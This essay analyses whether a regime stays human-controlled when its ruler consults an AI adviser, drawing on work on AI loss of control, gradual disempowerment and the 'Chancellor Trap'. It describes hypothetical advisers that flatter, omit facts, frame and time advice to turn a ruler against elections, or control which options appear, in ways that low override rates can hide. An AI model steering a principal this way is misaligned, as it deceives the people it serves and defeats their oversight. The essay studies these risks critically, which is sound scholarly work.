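Unlike most chatbot users, a head of state has officials and rivals who can correct an AI adviser. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right that people benefit from hearing points they had missed, a ruler with candid staff is well placed to resist a flattering AI adviser.

Many rulers, however, hear mainly from people who want to please them. An ordinary chatbot might be one of their more candid advisers, since more than a third of the considerations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment went against the user's leaning. The experiment's comparison group decided without any conversation, but a ruler without a chatbot may turn to courtiers. The same chatbot could make an isolated ruler more open to reasons and a well-advised ruler less open to them, if the well-advised ruler stopped listening to staff.

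Rulers are also less likely than ordinary users to discover their mistakes. People who regretted sending Claude's messages often felt that regret after a partner or relative had blocked or rejected them. People affected by a decree suspending elections have fewer ways to answer back, and officials may hide the public's anger from the ruler. A ruler's lack of regret is therefore even weaker evidence of autonomy than an ordinary user's.

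Rulers can choose their advisers too, and might choose flattering ones. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, so most people may want only a limited amount of flattery. Someone used to deference might want more. Sharma and colleagues found users who had Claude act as a servant and call them "Master", and suggest that this could inflate a person's sense of authority. We don't know how common that would be among heads of state.

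The experiments provide little evidence about the effects of three years of conversation. Most measured the effect of a few minutes' use, with models since replaced by stronger ones, and they can't show whether small changes add up or level off. They also report averages, and a few people can be strongly affected even when the average effect is small, which matters more when one person decides for a whole country.

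The evidence on dependence is even weaker. Severe reliance on Claude appeared in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, and distortion was more common when people relied heavily on Claude. But a single transcript can't show whether the user could manage without the chatbot, or whether a government could still pay pensions if it lost its AI adviser.

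## What it takes for a human to control a regime

Even if investigators knew exactly how the ruler turned against elections, they would still have to work out who controls the regime. The simplest method is to check who signed the decree. That is enough to establish formal control, which the ruler has in all six histories.

### What governments ask for

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails, the first of which is that "AI does what we want" and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Burnham wants this control "at every level", according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by the MP Liam Byrne (2026).

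Burnham was mainly worried about AI systems that build their own successors with little or no human involvement, and the guardrail suits that danger. But the guardrail assumes that people's wants are settled before the AI starts work. An AI adviser could satisfy it by changing what the ruler wants, just as the AI in Carroll and colleagues' example did best by converting Bob. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. That requirement is stricter than human control, and a ruler who has suspended elections will sooner or later fail to meet it.

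*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do, interpret their output, override it, and halt them with a stop button or similar control. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

In history D, the ruler can override the adviser at any time but no longer disagrees with it. The clause on automation bias comes closest to addressing this problem, but warning people did little to reduce the AI's influence in the experiments with flattering and slanted AI.

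The article probably wouldn't apply to the adviser anyway. The high-risk uses in *Annex III*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, include helping judges interpret the law, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and influencing how people vote. They don't include advising a head of government, even on whether to cancel an election. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, delays the rules for these uses until 2 December 2027 and gives public authorities until August 2030 to comply for systems already in use.

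Official definitions of losing control have a similar gap. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) reviewed such definitions and found that they generally describe people losing the ability to manage, direct or intervene in what AI systems do. In the six histories, the adviser never resists an instruction. A bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is broader, since it covers an AI that pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend. That might include the adviser in D if nobody meant it to turn rulers against elections, but this part of the definition wouldn't apply if its makers did mean it to.

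### Whose aims make the difference

Effective control depends on whether the ruler's aims make a difference to what the regime does. One way to test this is to imagine that the ruler becomes committed to elections again and orders a vote. If the ministries start printing ballots, the ruler seems to be in control.

However, the result can depend on how long one waits. The adviser in D would return to the subject on the next bad day, and the ruler might cancel the vote before the ballots were ready. The regime does what the ruler wants on any given day, but over a year its policy on elections keeps going back to whatever the adviser favours.

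*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This definition gives equal weight to deciding what to want and getting it, while most discussions of AI are about whether people can get what they want. Someone with perfectly obedient machines could therefore still lack control.

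On their account, being in control has four requirements:

- being able to set goals and later change them;
- having a working cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do, and acting;
- having enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- keeping the goals of the parts in line with the goals of the whole.

The ruler in history B has a problem with sensing, because reports about elections pass through a biased filter. The ruler in history E has given up some of the ability to change a goal. A ruler whose ministries pursued their own targets would fail the last requirement, even with sound convictions.

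Chin and colleagues add that control is relative to who has it and at what level, and that a person, a group, a machine or a combination of these can have it. The ruler and the adviser could therefore control the regime together even if the ruler couldn't alone. That may accurately describe some of the histories, but it leaves open whether to call such a regime human-controlled.

They also argue that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it. This could happen in History C, where the adviser has no target. If policy on elections drifts with the ruler's temper and the adviser's agreement, then nobody controls it.

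### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on is part of the process but controls very little. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore proposes two stricter conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from Fischer and Ravizza's account of responsibility. It treats the people and machines as a single decision-making system. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) explains that this system can include the surrounding legal and political institutions, so the conditions can apply to a whole regime.

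Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain it with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which people know something only if they would believe it if it were true and wouldn't believe it if it were false. A targeting system that tracks the facts would report children at a target if, and only if, they were there. It must also act on the commander's reasons, changing what it does when they change.

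A regime therefore has to give the ruler an accurate picture of the world and act on the ruler's reasons. Ministries that follow every order exactly act on the ruler's reasons perfectly. But in history B, the adviser doesn't give the ruler an accurate picture. It leaves out the quiet elections however many there were, so the ruler would believe that elections in a crisis usually end in riots even if hardly any did.

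Tracing means that at least one human understands what the system can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for it. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, an interview study with physicians, quotes the original wording, which allows this person to be a designer or a user of the system. An engineer at the company that trained the adviser might understand exactly how it persuades people and accept responsibility for that. Someone could then trace the decree to the engineer, but nobody elected or appointed the engineer to govern.

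Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition, which excludes manipulation, indoctrination and even strong nudging. The tracing condition, as Kozlovski states it, concerns only understanding and responsibility. The ruler in D fails it at first because they don't know what the adviser is doing. But if the ruler then reads the log, understands it, accepts full responsibility for the decree and keeps the conviction, they would seem to satisfy the tracing condition, even though the conviction's origin hasn't changed.

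Tracking also depends on whose reasons count, which Kozlovski considers one of its main difficulties. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as the extent to which a system's behaviour varies with the reasons and goals of its controllers. A regime with obedient ministries does very well at this if the ruler is the only controller, but badly if the relevant reasons include the citizens' claim to a vote, however honest the adviser was.

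Kozlovski's main concern is that reasons don't always favour one option. Suppose in a real emergency the reasons for postponing a vote and for holding it are about equally strong. Either decision would then track the reasons. An adviser could tip the ruler towards postponement every time, and the regime would never fail the test.

### Power over what someone wants

Political theorists have long studied how people can have power over someone who outranks them, and Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* draws on several of their accounts. On Robert Dahl's account, roughly, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do things B wouldn't otherwise do.

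In that sense, the advisers in A and D both have power over the ruler. The balanced evidence from the adviser in A also led the ruler to sign a decree the ruler would once have rejected. Bales accepts that power over people needn't disempower them, and gives Amy Allen's example of an honourable basketball coach. The coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but with the players' consent and to improve their skills.

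Steven Lukes pointed out that a person can also exercise power by influencing what others believe and want to suit his or her own interests. Lukes's account fits D better than Dahl's, provided the adviser or its makers have an interest in the outcome. It fits C less well, for much the same reason that an adviser with no target is hard to call a manipulator.

Philip Pettit holds that the ability to control someone is enough for domination, even if nobody uses it. Bales counts power over others as domination when it is illegitimate, and suggests that its legitimacy depends partly on whether the holder could use it in ways that go against or ignore their interests. On this view, a ruler who depends completely on an honest adviser is already under the adviser's power.

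Pettit's view may seem too strict for deciding who controls a regime, since bodyguards could kill the head of state they protect, yet we don't usually conclude that they run the country. But bodyguards have colleagues, officers and courts to fear. An adviser that supplied all the government's facts might have nothing comparable to restrain it.

Bales distinguishes domination from two other ways in which AI could disempower people. Incapacitation takes away people's ability to build decent lives, for example by cutting them off from food and shelter. Disenfranchisement means humans lose influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. A dictator's whims count as human influence, so a country under one-person rule is not disenfranchised in Bales's sense, even though most of its citizens would say they were disenfranchised.

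In a footnote, Bales considers AI systems that influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people want and believe. Bales thinks that this "isn't disenfranchisement" but raises similar issues, and that much of the paper's discussion applies to it too.

The definition seems to exclude the ruler's case. The ruler in D has as much influence over the country as before, and there would be no decree if the ruler refused to sign. But the source of the ruler's aims has changed. Someone trying to predict the country's laws in five years might learn more from what the adviser favoured than from the ruler's campaign speeches.

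### Which humans?

Humans other than the ruler can also control a regime. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people keep states roughly in line with their interests in two ways. One is deliberate action, such as voting. The other is that states need people's work and tend to collapse if they fail to meet people's basic needs. This second way is easy to overlook because it has always been there.

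In the opening case, human clerks and soldiers have to carry out the decree that takes away the vote, and they could refuse. If AI systems took over their jobs, the ruler would no longer need their cooperation. If the state were also funded by taxes on AI profits rather than on its citizens' wages, Kulveit and colleagues expect it would have little incentive to represent those citizens. One human might then control the regime more completely than any earlier dictator could, while everyone else had almost no influence.

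Bales remarks that a cruel dictator losing control of society is different from people losing democratic control of it. Both the dictatorship and the democracy count as "human-controlled". The term excludes rule by machines but doesn't depend on how many humans have power, so it can apply to a tyranny.

### Five per cent a month

An invented calculation shows how far a ruler's views can move while the ruler still makes every decision. Views about elections are scored from 0 (always hold them) to 100 (suspend them). The ruler starts at 0 and an adviser stays at 100. Each month the ruler moves 5% of the remaining distance towards the adviser.

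The ruler moves 5 points in the first month, to 5, and 4.75 points in the second, to 9.75. After each month, 95% of the previous gap remains, so after 36 months the gap is 0.95^36, or about 16%, of its original size. The ruler's position is then 16% the original one and 84% the adviser's. The ruler crosses the midpoint in the fourteenth month and never moves more than 5 points in a month.

The ruler has complete formal control throughout, considering the question every month, reaching a view and acting on it. The 16% figure measures how much of the ruler's starting position remains. It is not evidence that the ruler has only 16% control left, because it doesn't show why the rest of that position has gone.

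Suppose instead that the adviser changes position with the evidence. For two years the country is in a real emergency, the evidence favours suspension, and the adviser stays at 100. Then the violence stops, the evidence favours elections, and the adviser moves to 0. The next table compares this case with the original one and with a third, in which the adviser has a fixed aim but a minister at 0 pulls the ruler back by 5% of the distance each month.

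| Month | Adviser fixed at 100 | Adviser follows the evidence | Adviser fixed at 100, minister at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 46 | 46 | 36 |
| 24 | 71 | 71 | 46 |
| 36 | 84 | 38 | 49 |

Over two years, a ruler whose adviser follows the evidence and one whose adviser has a fixed aim both move from 0 to 71, by the same monthly steps. Their positions diverge only when the facts change. The first ruler is back on the side of elections within seven months, while the second keeps moving towards suspending them. In both cases, exactly 16% of the starting position remains at the end, even though the first ruler has learned from the adviser and the second has been steered.

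So the movement alone can't show whether the ruler is in control, because that also depends on what guides the adviser. The ruler can't find out just by waiting either, since an adviser with a fixed aim may be right for years. If the emergency had lasted all three years, both rulers would have finished at 84, and an outsider could have told the advisers apart only by testing them on other questions.

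The minister's case gives another reason to distrust the 16% figure. With two people influencing the ruler, the ruler's starting position fades faster, to about 2% after three years. Yet the adviser is much less successful, and the ruler still narrowly favours elections. Listening to more people leaves a ruler with less of their original opinion but can make it harder for any one person to capture the ruler.

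History C needs a different model, since the adviser there has no position of its own. In this model, the adviser is always on the ruler's side of 50 and 10 points further out. The gap never closes, so the ruler moves half a point every month, or 18 points in three years. A ruler who began at 51 ends at 69, and one who began at 49 ends at 31. The starting position determines the whole outcome, but an initial difference of two points, which could come from a bad night's sleep, grows to 38.

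The 5% rate is invented, and real people's views might stop shifting after a while or change all at once. But at 1% or 20% a month, we would still need to know whether the adviser was responding to evidence.

### Choosing from someone else's list

A ruler can also lose control of a regime while keeping the same convictions. RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) is an interview with Benjamin Boudreaux, who worked with the mathematician Alvin Moon to model how groups of people could lose their collective ability to decide. They started from social choice theory, the mathematics of group decisions, and added AI systems to the groups.

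They identified three ways this could happen. People may automate themselves out of decisions, which Boudreaux calls disenfranchisement, using the word more narrowly than Bales does. AI systems may in effect become members of the deciding group. Or an AI may have no vote but shape the options people see, which is agenda control. Boudreaux considers this the most subtle, because people don't know about options they never saw.

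Suppose the ruler still believes in elections and asks how to hold one during the unrest. The adviser offers a vote now under army guard, with a high risk of deaths, or a delay of six months or a year. It doesn't mention voting region by region as each becomes calm. The ruler sincerely wants a vote as soon as it is safe, and so chooses six months. Six months later, the adviser offers the same options and the ruler chooses the same delay.

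As in history B, the adviser leaves something out. In B the omission turns the ruler against elections, but here the ruler would pass every test of autonomy that concerns only the conviction. The ruler also keeps some effective control, because a ruler with different aims would have chosen a different item from the list. But the ruler can't get the outcome that best fits their own aims.

Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. Trends matter more than any single reading, since each act of delegation may be sensible on its own. All three measures are worth recording, but the override rate is ambiguous. A low rate could mean that the adviser is excellent or that the ruler has been captured. An adviser that controls the agenda could also steer the ruler despite a high rate,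 if the ruler often rejected its first choice but took the second from the same list.

Boudreaux's own habit of setting out ideas before consulting a model is a better precaution. A ruler could draw up the options with ministers first and then ask the adviser what they had missed. The adviser could still argue against voting region by region, but it couldn't leave that option off the list.

### The emperor and the paperwork

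Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, uses Chinese history to describe a related danger. Niu distinguishes *auctoritas*, the right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern by processing information. Emperors always had *auctoritas*, but they couldn't read every report from a vast territory, so *potestas* could pass to whoever handled the documents. Niu calls this the Chancellor Trap and describes three versions.

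Under the Qin dynasty, the chancellor Zhao Gao was planning a revolt and wanted to know which officials would obey him. He presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked whether the chancellor was mistaken. Some officials kept quiet, some agreed that it was a horse, and some said it was a deer. Zhao Gao later had the last group prosecuted, and everyone else learned that they could be punished for contradicting him. The emperor had recognised the deer, but he could no longer rely on his officials to tell him the truth about anything he couldn't see for himself.

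The Tang emperors lost control over which reports reached them first. After the An Lushan rebellion they needed to send military orders quickly, so they used palace eunuchs to bypass a slow civil service. The eunuchs began as messengers and came to decide which papers were urgent. As Niu points out, they didn't have to forge anything. If a report of famine arrived after the emperor had approved a military campaign, he had made that decision without considering the famine.

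In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor, founder of the Ming dynasty, abolished the office of prime minister to keep power in his own hands. No single person could do all the work, so a Grand Secretariat developed to read incoming papers and attach a proposed reply to each one. Only the emperor could approve a reply in vermilion ink. Approving a draft took a moment, but rejecting it meant thinking the matter through again and writing a new one. Niu argues that in practice the proposed reply became the final one.

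Niu finds a modern counterpart for each. Training on human approval can reward an AI for agreeing with its user. Search systems select which documents a user sees, and the user can't see what was left out. Chatbots write fluent drafts that are easier to accept than to check. Niu cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal as a case in which officials kept the right to decide but seldom used it. Case officers could in theory review each family's file, but once an algorithm had marked a family as high-risk, the presumption of fraud was almost impossible to overcome.

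The comparison with the Qin court is the weakest. Zhao Gao's officials knew the truth and were afraid to say it, but a chatbot's flattery doesn't come from fear of prosecution. The Tang and Ming comparisons are closer because they depend on limited time and the order of paperwork, not on the intermediary's motives. Even so, emperors could take power back abruptly. The Jiajing Emperor had his former senior grand secretary, Xia Yan, executed in 1548. A modern ruler may find it harder to remove an AI that drafts replies for every ministry, because no rival faction is waiting to take over the work.

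Niu also analyses data from a range of countries between 2016 and 2024. States with more administrative capacity and more digital government had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. Niu thinks capable governments may absorb failures internally, out of public view. They may also have fewer failures, and it is impossible to tell which from a count of public incidents. The data measure how visible AI failures are to the public, not what rulers believed or whether their orders had the effects they wanted, so the argument about rulers rests on the history.

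Niu proposes restoring some friction to the process in a form that others can audit. For example, a clerk could pick twenty reports a week at random from those the system had left out and put them on the ruler's desk. That would have helped a Tang emperor, who would have known what to do about a famine. It would help the ruler in D much less, because he or she might see most of the reports as another reason to put off the vote.

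## What each account implies for calling the regime human-controlled

The accounts of autonomy seem to bear on human control through a short argument:

1. Whoever's will settles a regime's decisions controls the regime.
2. The ruler's will settles this regime's decisions.
3. So if the ruler's will is the ruler's own, a human controls the regime.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but either premise can be false. The argument also applies only to rulers whose will is their own. If a ruler's will isn't their own, it doesn't follow that no human controls the regime.

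### Whose will settles a decision?

The first premise assumes that a single will settles each decision. In *Desperately Seeking Sourcehood*, Tierney and Glick describe a case that casts doubt on this. A mafia boss hires an assassin to kill an enemy, and the assassin poisons the enemy's dinner on a Thursday evening. Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias had proposed that the source of an event is the cause with the strongest link to it. Tierney and Glick reply that a link can be strong in two ways. The assassin's decision fixes the details, since a different decision would have meant another method or another day. The boss's decision makes the death more certain, because a hired assassin will go ahead even in the rain or with a cold, and if the attempt fails, the boss can hire someone else.

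History D, in which the adviser influences the ruler through framing and timing, is similar. The ruler decided the decree's date, wording and duration. But the adviser did more than the ruler to determine that elections would be suspended, because it kept trying and would probably have brought about some suspension whatever the news or the ruler's mood.

Tierney and Glick consider several verdicts on the killing. If neither decision is its source, both killers escape blame, which is absurd. If only one is, a guilty person escapes blame. They find it most natural to hold both responsible, though they argue that Deery and Nahmias would have to give up their defence of free will to say this. No similar problem arises in saying that two parties control a regime. The first premise should therefore allow for more than one will, and the ruler's share of control doesn't rule out somebody else's.

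### How much does the ruler's will settle?

The second premise is false of a figurehead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of one who authorises decisions that others force them to sign. Nobody forces the ruler considered here to sign anything, but a ruler can also lose control of decisions just by being short of time and information.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what a set of projects is worth. A superior who succeeds picks their own favourite. If only the subordinate succeeds, the superior approves the subordinate's proposal, because a blind choice could be much worse. The superior could still overrule the subordinate, but has no good reason to. Overwork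 and urgent deadlines make such approvals more common. Aghion and Tirole remark that a country's president has real control over only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the ruler understands 20% of the choices that reach the palace and the adviser independently understands 90%. The ruler makes the real decision in 20% of cases. The adviser makes it in 72% (90% of the remaining 80%), and in the other 8% nothing happens. If the two would agree on the best option nine times out of ten, the ruler still gets the option they prefer about 85% of the time. If they would agree only three times out of ten, the figure falls to about 42%.

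The model treats the ruler's preferences as fixed. If the adviser changed those preferences until they always matched its own, the ruler would get their favourite option 92% of the time. The ruler would seem to have gained control, but the adviser would still make 72% of the decisions and would also have determined what the ruler wanted.

Ordinary users face a similar gap. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that a user who still decides whether to use an AI's output doesn't thereby control the action that follows. Control also depends on whether the user can revise an earlier instruction. For the ruler, that means being able to reopen the question of elections after the ministries have begun to act on the decree.

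### An emperor without power and a ruler without convictions

In 1898 the Guangxu Emperor of China issued many reform edicts over about a hundred days. His aunt, the Empress Dowager Cixi, then took over the government and confined him, and decrees continued to appear in his name until he died ten years later. Even if his belief in reform was entirely his own, it made almost no difference to what the government did after that. The Chinese state was still under human control because Cixi controlled it. If automated ministries that no person directed had confined him instead, an emperor with the same convictions would have headed a regime that no human controlled.

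A ruler can also lack autonomy while the regime remains under human control. If a court chamberlain did what the adviser does in D, the conviction would be no more the ruler's own than it is in D, but few people would say that the country had escaped human control. Its policy on elections would depend on the aims of a human, the chamberlain. Calling a regime "human-controlled" requires some human's will to be effective, but not necessarily the ruler's. This is also why Bales can count a lone dictator's whims as human influence.

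Suppose the chamberlain dies and the ruler keeps the conviction. If a minister then changed the ruler's mind, nobody would be there to change it back. The ruler therefore has effective control, even though the conviction came from someone else. Similarly, if the ruler in D stopped using the AI adviser, the country could return to human control before the ruler had reconsidered anything.

Although the ruler is for now keeping the decree the adviser favoured, the policy would change if the ruler's aims did, which is what effective control requires. The case for calling the regime human-controlled would be weaker if the adviser had also left the ruler unable to reconsider, because the adviser's influence would then continue after it had gone.

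### Where did the shaping aims come from?

When a ruler's conviction isn't their own, we need to know whose aims shaped it. One way to find out is to ask whose change of mind would have changed the AI's advice.

Some of the control might lie with the adviser's developer. Suppose the company trained the adviser to favour postponing elections because it expected the present government to renew its contracts. If the company's directors changed their minds, they could retrain the adviser, and its advice would change. Humans would then have much of the control over the country's election policy, but no citizen would have chosen them, and they might live abroad. *The social consequences of AI delegation* warns that when a few developers systematically nudge the values of a whole population, they have influence over collective outcomes that has no clear precedent and no established framework for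 governing it. Where one person rules, developers may need to influence only that person.

A slant in the advice could also come from another official. Someone in the ruler's office with access to the adviser's standing instructions might add a line about the dangers of voting. That official would be doing what the chamberlain did with a more effective tool, and the regime would be human-controlled in the same unattractive sense.

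If the slant emerged from training without anyone intending it, no human's aims explain the direction of the advice, whether the adviser has an aim of its own or only a tendency. The developer may be to blame for not correcting the slant, but that doesn't mean the developer was steering the country.

In history C, nobody's aims shape the advice, so the ruler has no rival for control. But even the ruler doesn't have steady control of the policy, because it drifts with the ruler's moods.

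These sources can also combine, as would be expected if Hadshar is right to doubt that human and AI power can be clearly separated. For example, an official might add a mild instruction that the system then exaggerates because of its training.

Investigators could put the same questions to copies of the adviser that other governments use. If every copy leans towards suspension, the slant probably comes from training, whether or not anyone intended it. If only this ruler's copy does, they should check who has access to its instructions. If each copy leans whichever way its own ruler does, the country has the adviser in C.

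### The verdicts side by side

The table collects the verdicts on the conviction and adds what each history implies for human control. "Disputed" means that accounts of the same kind disagree, or that the verdict depends on how one applies them.

| History | Endorsement | Historical | Reasons-responsive | Relational | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: balanced evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if other sources of facts survive | Yes, by the ruler |
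| B: selective truths | Yes | Disputed | Disputed: yes if others can reach the ruler | Disputed: self-trust is too high | The ruler decides, but whoever chose the selection may share control |
| C: constant agreement | Yes | Disputed | Probably not | Disputed: self-trust is too high | No rival has control, but the ruler's control is unsteady |
| D: framing and timing | Yes | Disputed: no on most tests | Disputed | No | Depends on whose aims the advice serves, if anyone's |
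| E: requested firmness | Disputed: yes on most versions | Yes | Probably not | Disputed: yes when asking, less clear later | Yes, but the ruler has made it harder to change course |
| F: lifelong tutoring | Yes | Depends on the lessons | Depends on the lessons | Probably not | Depends on who set the lessons and who could replace the tutor |

Only A gets a clear yes on nearly every account. The endorsement column hardly varies, so it doesn't help much in deciding who controls the regime. It does rule out one kind of puppet, a ruler who signs under protest.

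The accounts disagree about B because the ruler reasons soundly from faulty evidence. This is fairly encouraging for human control, as long as someone with the missing figures can reach the ruler. If the adviser also decides who gets to meet the ruler, the ruler's openness to evidence does much less to preserve human control.

The disagreement about C arises because the adviser has no target. The important point for human control is that the ruler could have become confident in almost any policy, so the ruler's stated principles tell citizens little about what the government will do next year.

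In D, the reasons-responsive verdict depends on whether the adviser counts as part of how the ruler decides. It should count when the question is who has control, because the ministries act on whatever the ruler ends up believing. D also shows most clearly why a failure of autonomy doesn't settle who has control, since the same steering could serve a company, an official or nobody.

E passes the historical tests because the ruler asked for the change, and probably fails the reasons-responsive test because the ruler asked to become harder to persuade. The ruler still controls the regime through an earlier decision, much as Homer's Odysseus controlled his ship while tied to the mast. Odysseus couldn't change its course then, but his crew was following his earlier order to tie him up and ignore his pleas until they had passed the Sirens. However, Odysseus knew when the danger would end, and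 his crew then untied him, whereas the ruler set no end date and told nobody to reverse the change.

The accounts disagree about F because good lessons don't remove the ruler's dependence on the tutor, so human control might last only while the tutor behaves well. Who set the lessons also matters, though less as time passes. If the ruler's parents chose the lessons thirty years ago, they shaped the ruler, but they don't control today's government unless they can still change what the tutor teaches.

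### Three ways of using the label

The simplest approach is to classify a regime as either human-controlled or not, with nothing in between. Laws and treaties often need a yes-or-no answer. But if the ruler's signature is enough, D passes as easily as A. If the ruler must personally make most of the decisions, ordinary governments fail too, as Aghion and Tirole's remark about presidents suggests. A workable test would have to fall somewhere between these two standards, and people would disagree about where.

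Control could instead come in degrees. This fits ordinary speech, since people say that a weak king had some control over his ministers. It also avoids choosing between the mafia boss and the assassin. But it isn't clear what the scale should measure. The boss does more to determine whether the enemy dies, and the assassin does more to determine how. Tierney and Glick find no way in Deery and Nahmias's account to weigh one against the other. A ruler could similarly score high for details and low for outcomes. Measuring how much of their starting position a ruler kept can also mislead, because it doesn't distinguish learning from being steered. In the 5% calculation, a ruler who learned from an adviser and a ruler whom an adviser steered both kept the same 16%.

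The third way is to give separate answers about who decides, whose aims the decision serves, and who can reverse it.

| Case | Who decides | Whose aims | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The emperor after 1898 | Cixi | Cixi's | Cixi |
| D, with a chamberlain | The ruler | The chamberlain's | The ruler, by dismissing the chamberlain |
| D, with a slant the developer chose | The ruler | The developer's | The developer, or a ruler who drops the adviser |
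| D, with a slant nobody chose | The ruler | No human's | The ruler, by dropping the adviser, or the developer, by correcting it |
| C | The ruler | The ruler's, but largely by accident | The ruler, though nothing prompts it |

The reversal column describes who has the means. In D the ruler also needs a reason to use them, and doesn't see one.

This approach distinguishes cases that the other two treat as the same. Its drawback is that people can quote whichever answer suits them. The government will correctly say that a human decides, and its opponents will be equally correct that the policy serves a foreign company. Still, a citizen who hears both answers knows more than one who hears that the regime is "70% human-controlled". Where a law needs a yes or no, its drafters could specify which of the three answers it depends on.

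### The ruler's responsibility

Whether the ruler is to blame for the decree is partly a question about autonomy. *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* describes Fischer's view of the cases in which neuroscientists make Plum kill. Fischer thinks Plum can be responsible if they only designed him at the start of his life, but not if they manipulate him directly just before he acts, because then the reasoning that moves him isn't his own in the sense responsibility requires.

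On Fischer's division, the ruler in D could have a better excuse than the ruler in F, although people often think a lifetime's indoctrination is the better excuse. The adviser in D intervened repeatedly in an adult's deliberations, whereas a tutor who shaped a child and then stepped back is more like the designer. The comparison is inexact because no single conversation in D worked like the neuroscientists' button, and the tutor in F may never have stepped back.

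Even if the steering partly excuses the ruler for holding the conviction, it doesn't excuse every choice that made the steering possible. Tierney and Glick describe a distracted driver who crashes at a pothole. The driver is no less to blame even though the pothole might have led to a crash in more circumstances than the inattention would have. A head of state who consults the same adviser most days for three years, on matters that affect millions of people, and never asks anyone to check it, is similarly negligent. This charge applies in B, C and D. It is weakest in F, because a child can't choose a tutor and may grow up without learning that a tutor needs checking.

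The ruler isn't necessarily less responsible because a scheming official or a careless developer is also responsible. In many political systems, ministers are expected to answer for their departments' mistakes even when they didn't cause them. The ruler accepted a similar duty by taking office.

### Complaints and remedies

The citizens' complaint against the decree doesn't depend on whether the ruler acted autonomously. They have lost their vote whether the ruler reached the conviction alone, through a chamberlain or through an AI.

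The remedy, however, does depend on who or what controls the policy. Tierney and Glick note that if the pothole is the more stable cause of crashes, filling it in may be the most effective way to prevent one, even though the driver is to blame. If the adviser in D is the more stable cause of the suspension, removing the ruler might achieve little. A successor who inherited the adviser could take office committed to elections and lose that commitment within three years. The citizens would do better to remove the adviser, or at least make sure somebody independent can check it. In A, they would do better to remove the ruler, who would probably reach the same view from the same evidence with a different adviser. In C, replacing the ruler might change the policy, but only because the next ruler would have different moods.

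### Has anyone kept the promise?

Whether a government has kept a promise of human control depends on what it promised. If it promised that a human would make the final decision, it has kept that promise in all six histories. But the promise is worth little if the human approves whatever the system produces. *The social consequences of AI delegation* holds that people in this position need the time, information, incentives and engagement to contest a system's output. The ruler in B lacks information. The ruler in C has ample time and access to information, but no incentive to look for anything that would spoil the agreement.

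A government might promise more than human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), autonomy includes having values that don't result from manipulation or deception. The manipulation in D would break a promise to protect leaders' autonomy in this sense, even if it served a human. It might not break a promise of human control alone, because the chamberlain is human. A government could keep either promise while breaking the other.

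Citizens probably hear "human control" as a promise that people like them will keep a say. On that reading, the decree breaks the promise in every history, including A. Kulveit and colleagues contrast the slow weakening of human influence with the abrupt takeovers that people usually discuss. A slow failure would be harder to spot, because there may be no day on which anyone could say that the government had broken its word.

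### Does only the quality of the rule matter?

The term "human-controlled" describes who controls a regime and doesn't imply that it governs well. Some people might think control is unimportant as long as the regime does govern well. Forethought expects future AI systems, on average, to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected human would, although it adds that more training for economically useful work could make them less nice. If a kind AI adviser influenced a cruel ruler, the laws might improve, and it would be reasonable to prefer living under those laws to living under the ruler's own ideas.

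In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people can lose something vital even to an AI that acts in their best interests. Krook compares their position to conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in their own interests. People would have to either decide for themselves, with worse results, or submit to the AI. Krook thinks no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy, and supports this with the example of the "happy slave". Slaveholders in the American South claimed that the people they enslaved were content, but contentment would not have justified slavery.

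The claim that no reward could be enough goes too far, since many families accept a guardian for a relative with severe dementia. The argument also concerns the people living under the AI's decisions. Citizens under one-person rule already live under somebody else's will, so the argument counts against an autonomous autocrat as much as against a captured one. It doesn't show that citizens are better off under the autonomous one.

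Krook's example supports a more practical reply. Visitors from the North remarked on how happy slaves looked singing in the fields, but Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery, wrote that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. People who can't refuse a power over them may look content when they aren't, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well it treats them. In a country without elections, most of the evidence that the regime governs well may come from the regime itself, and the ruler may hear it in the adviser's summaries. Even someone who cares only about the quality of the rule therefore needs people who can judge it independently and change it when it is bad.

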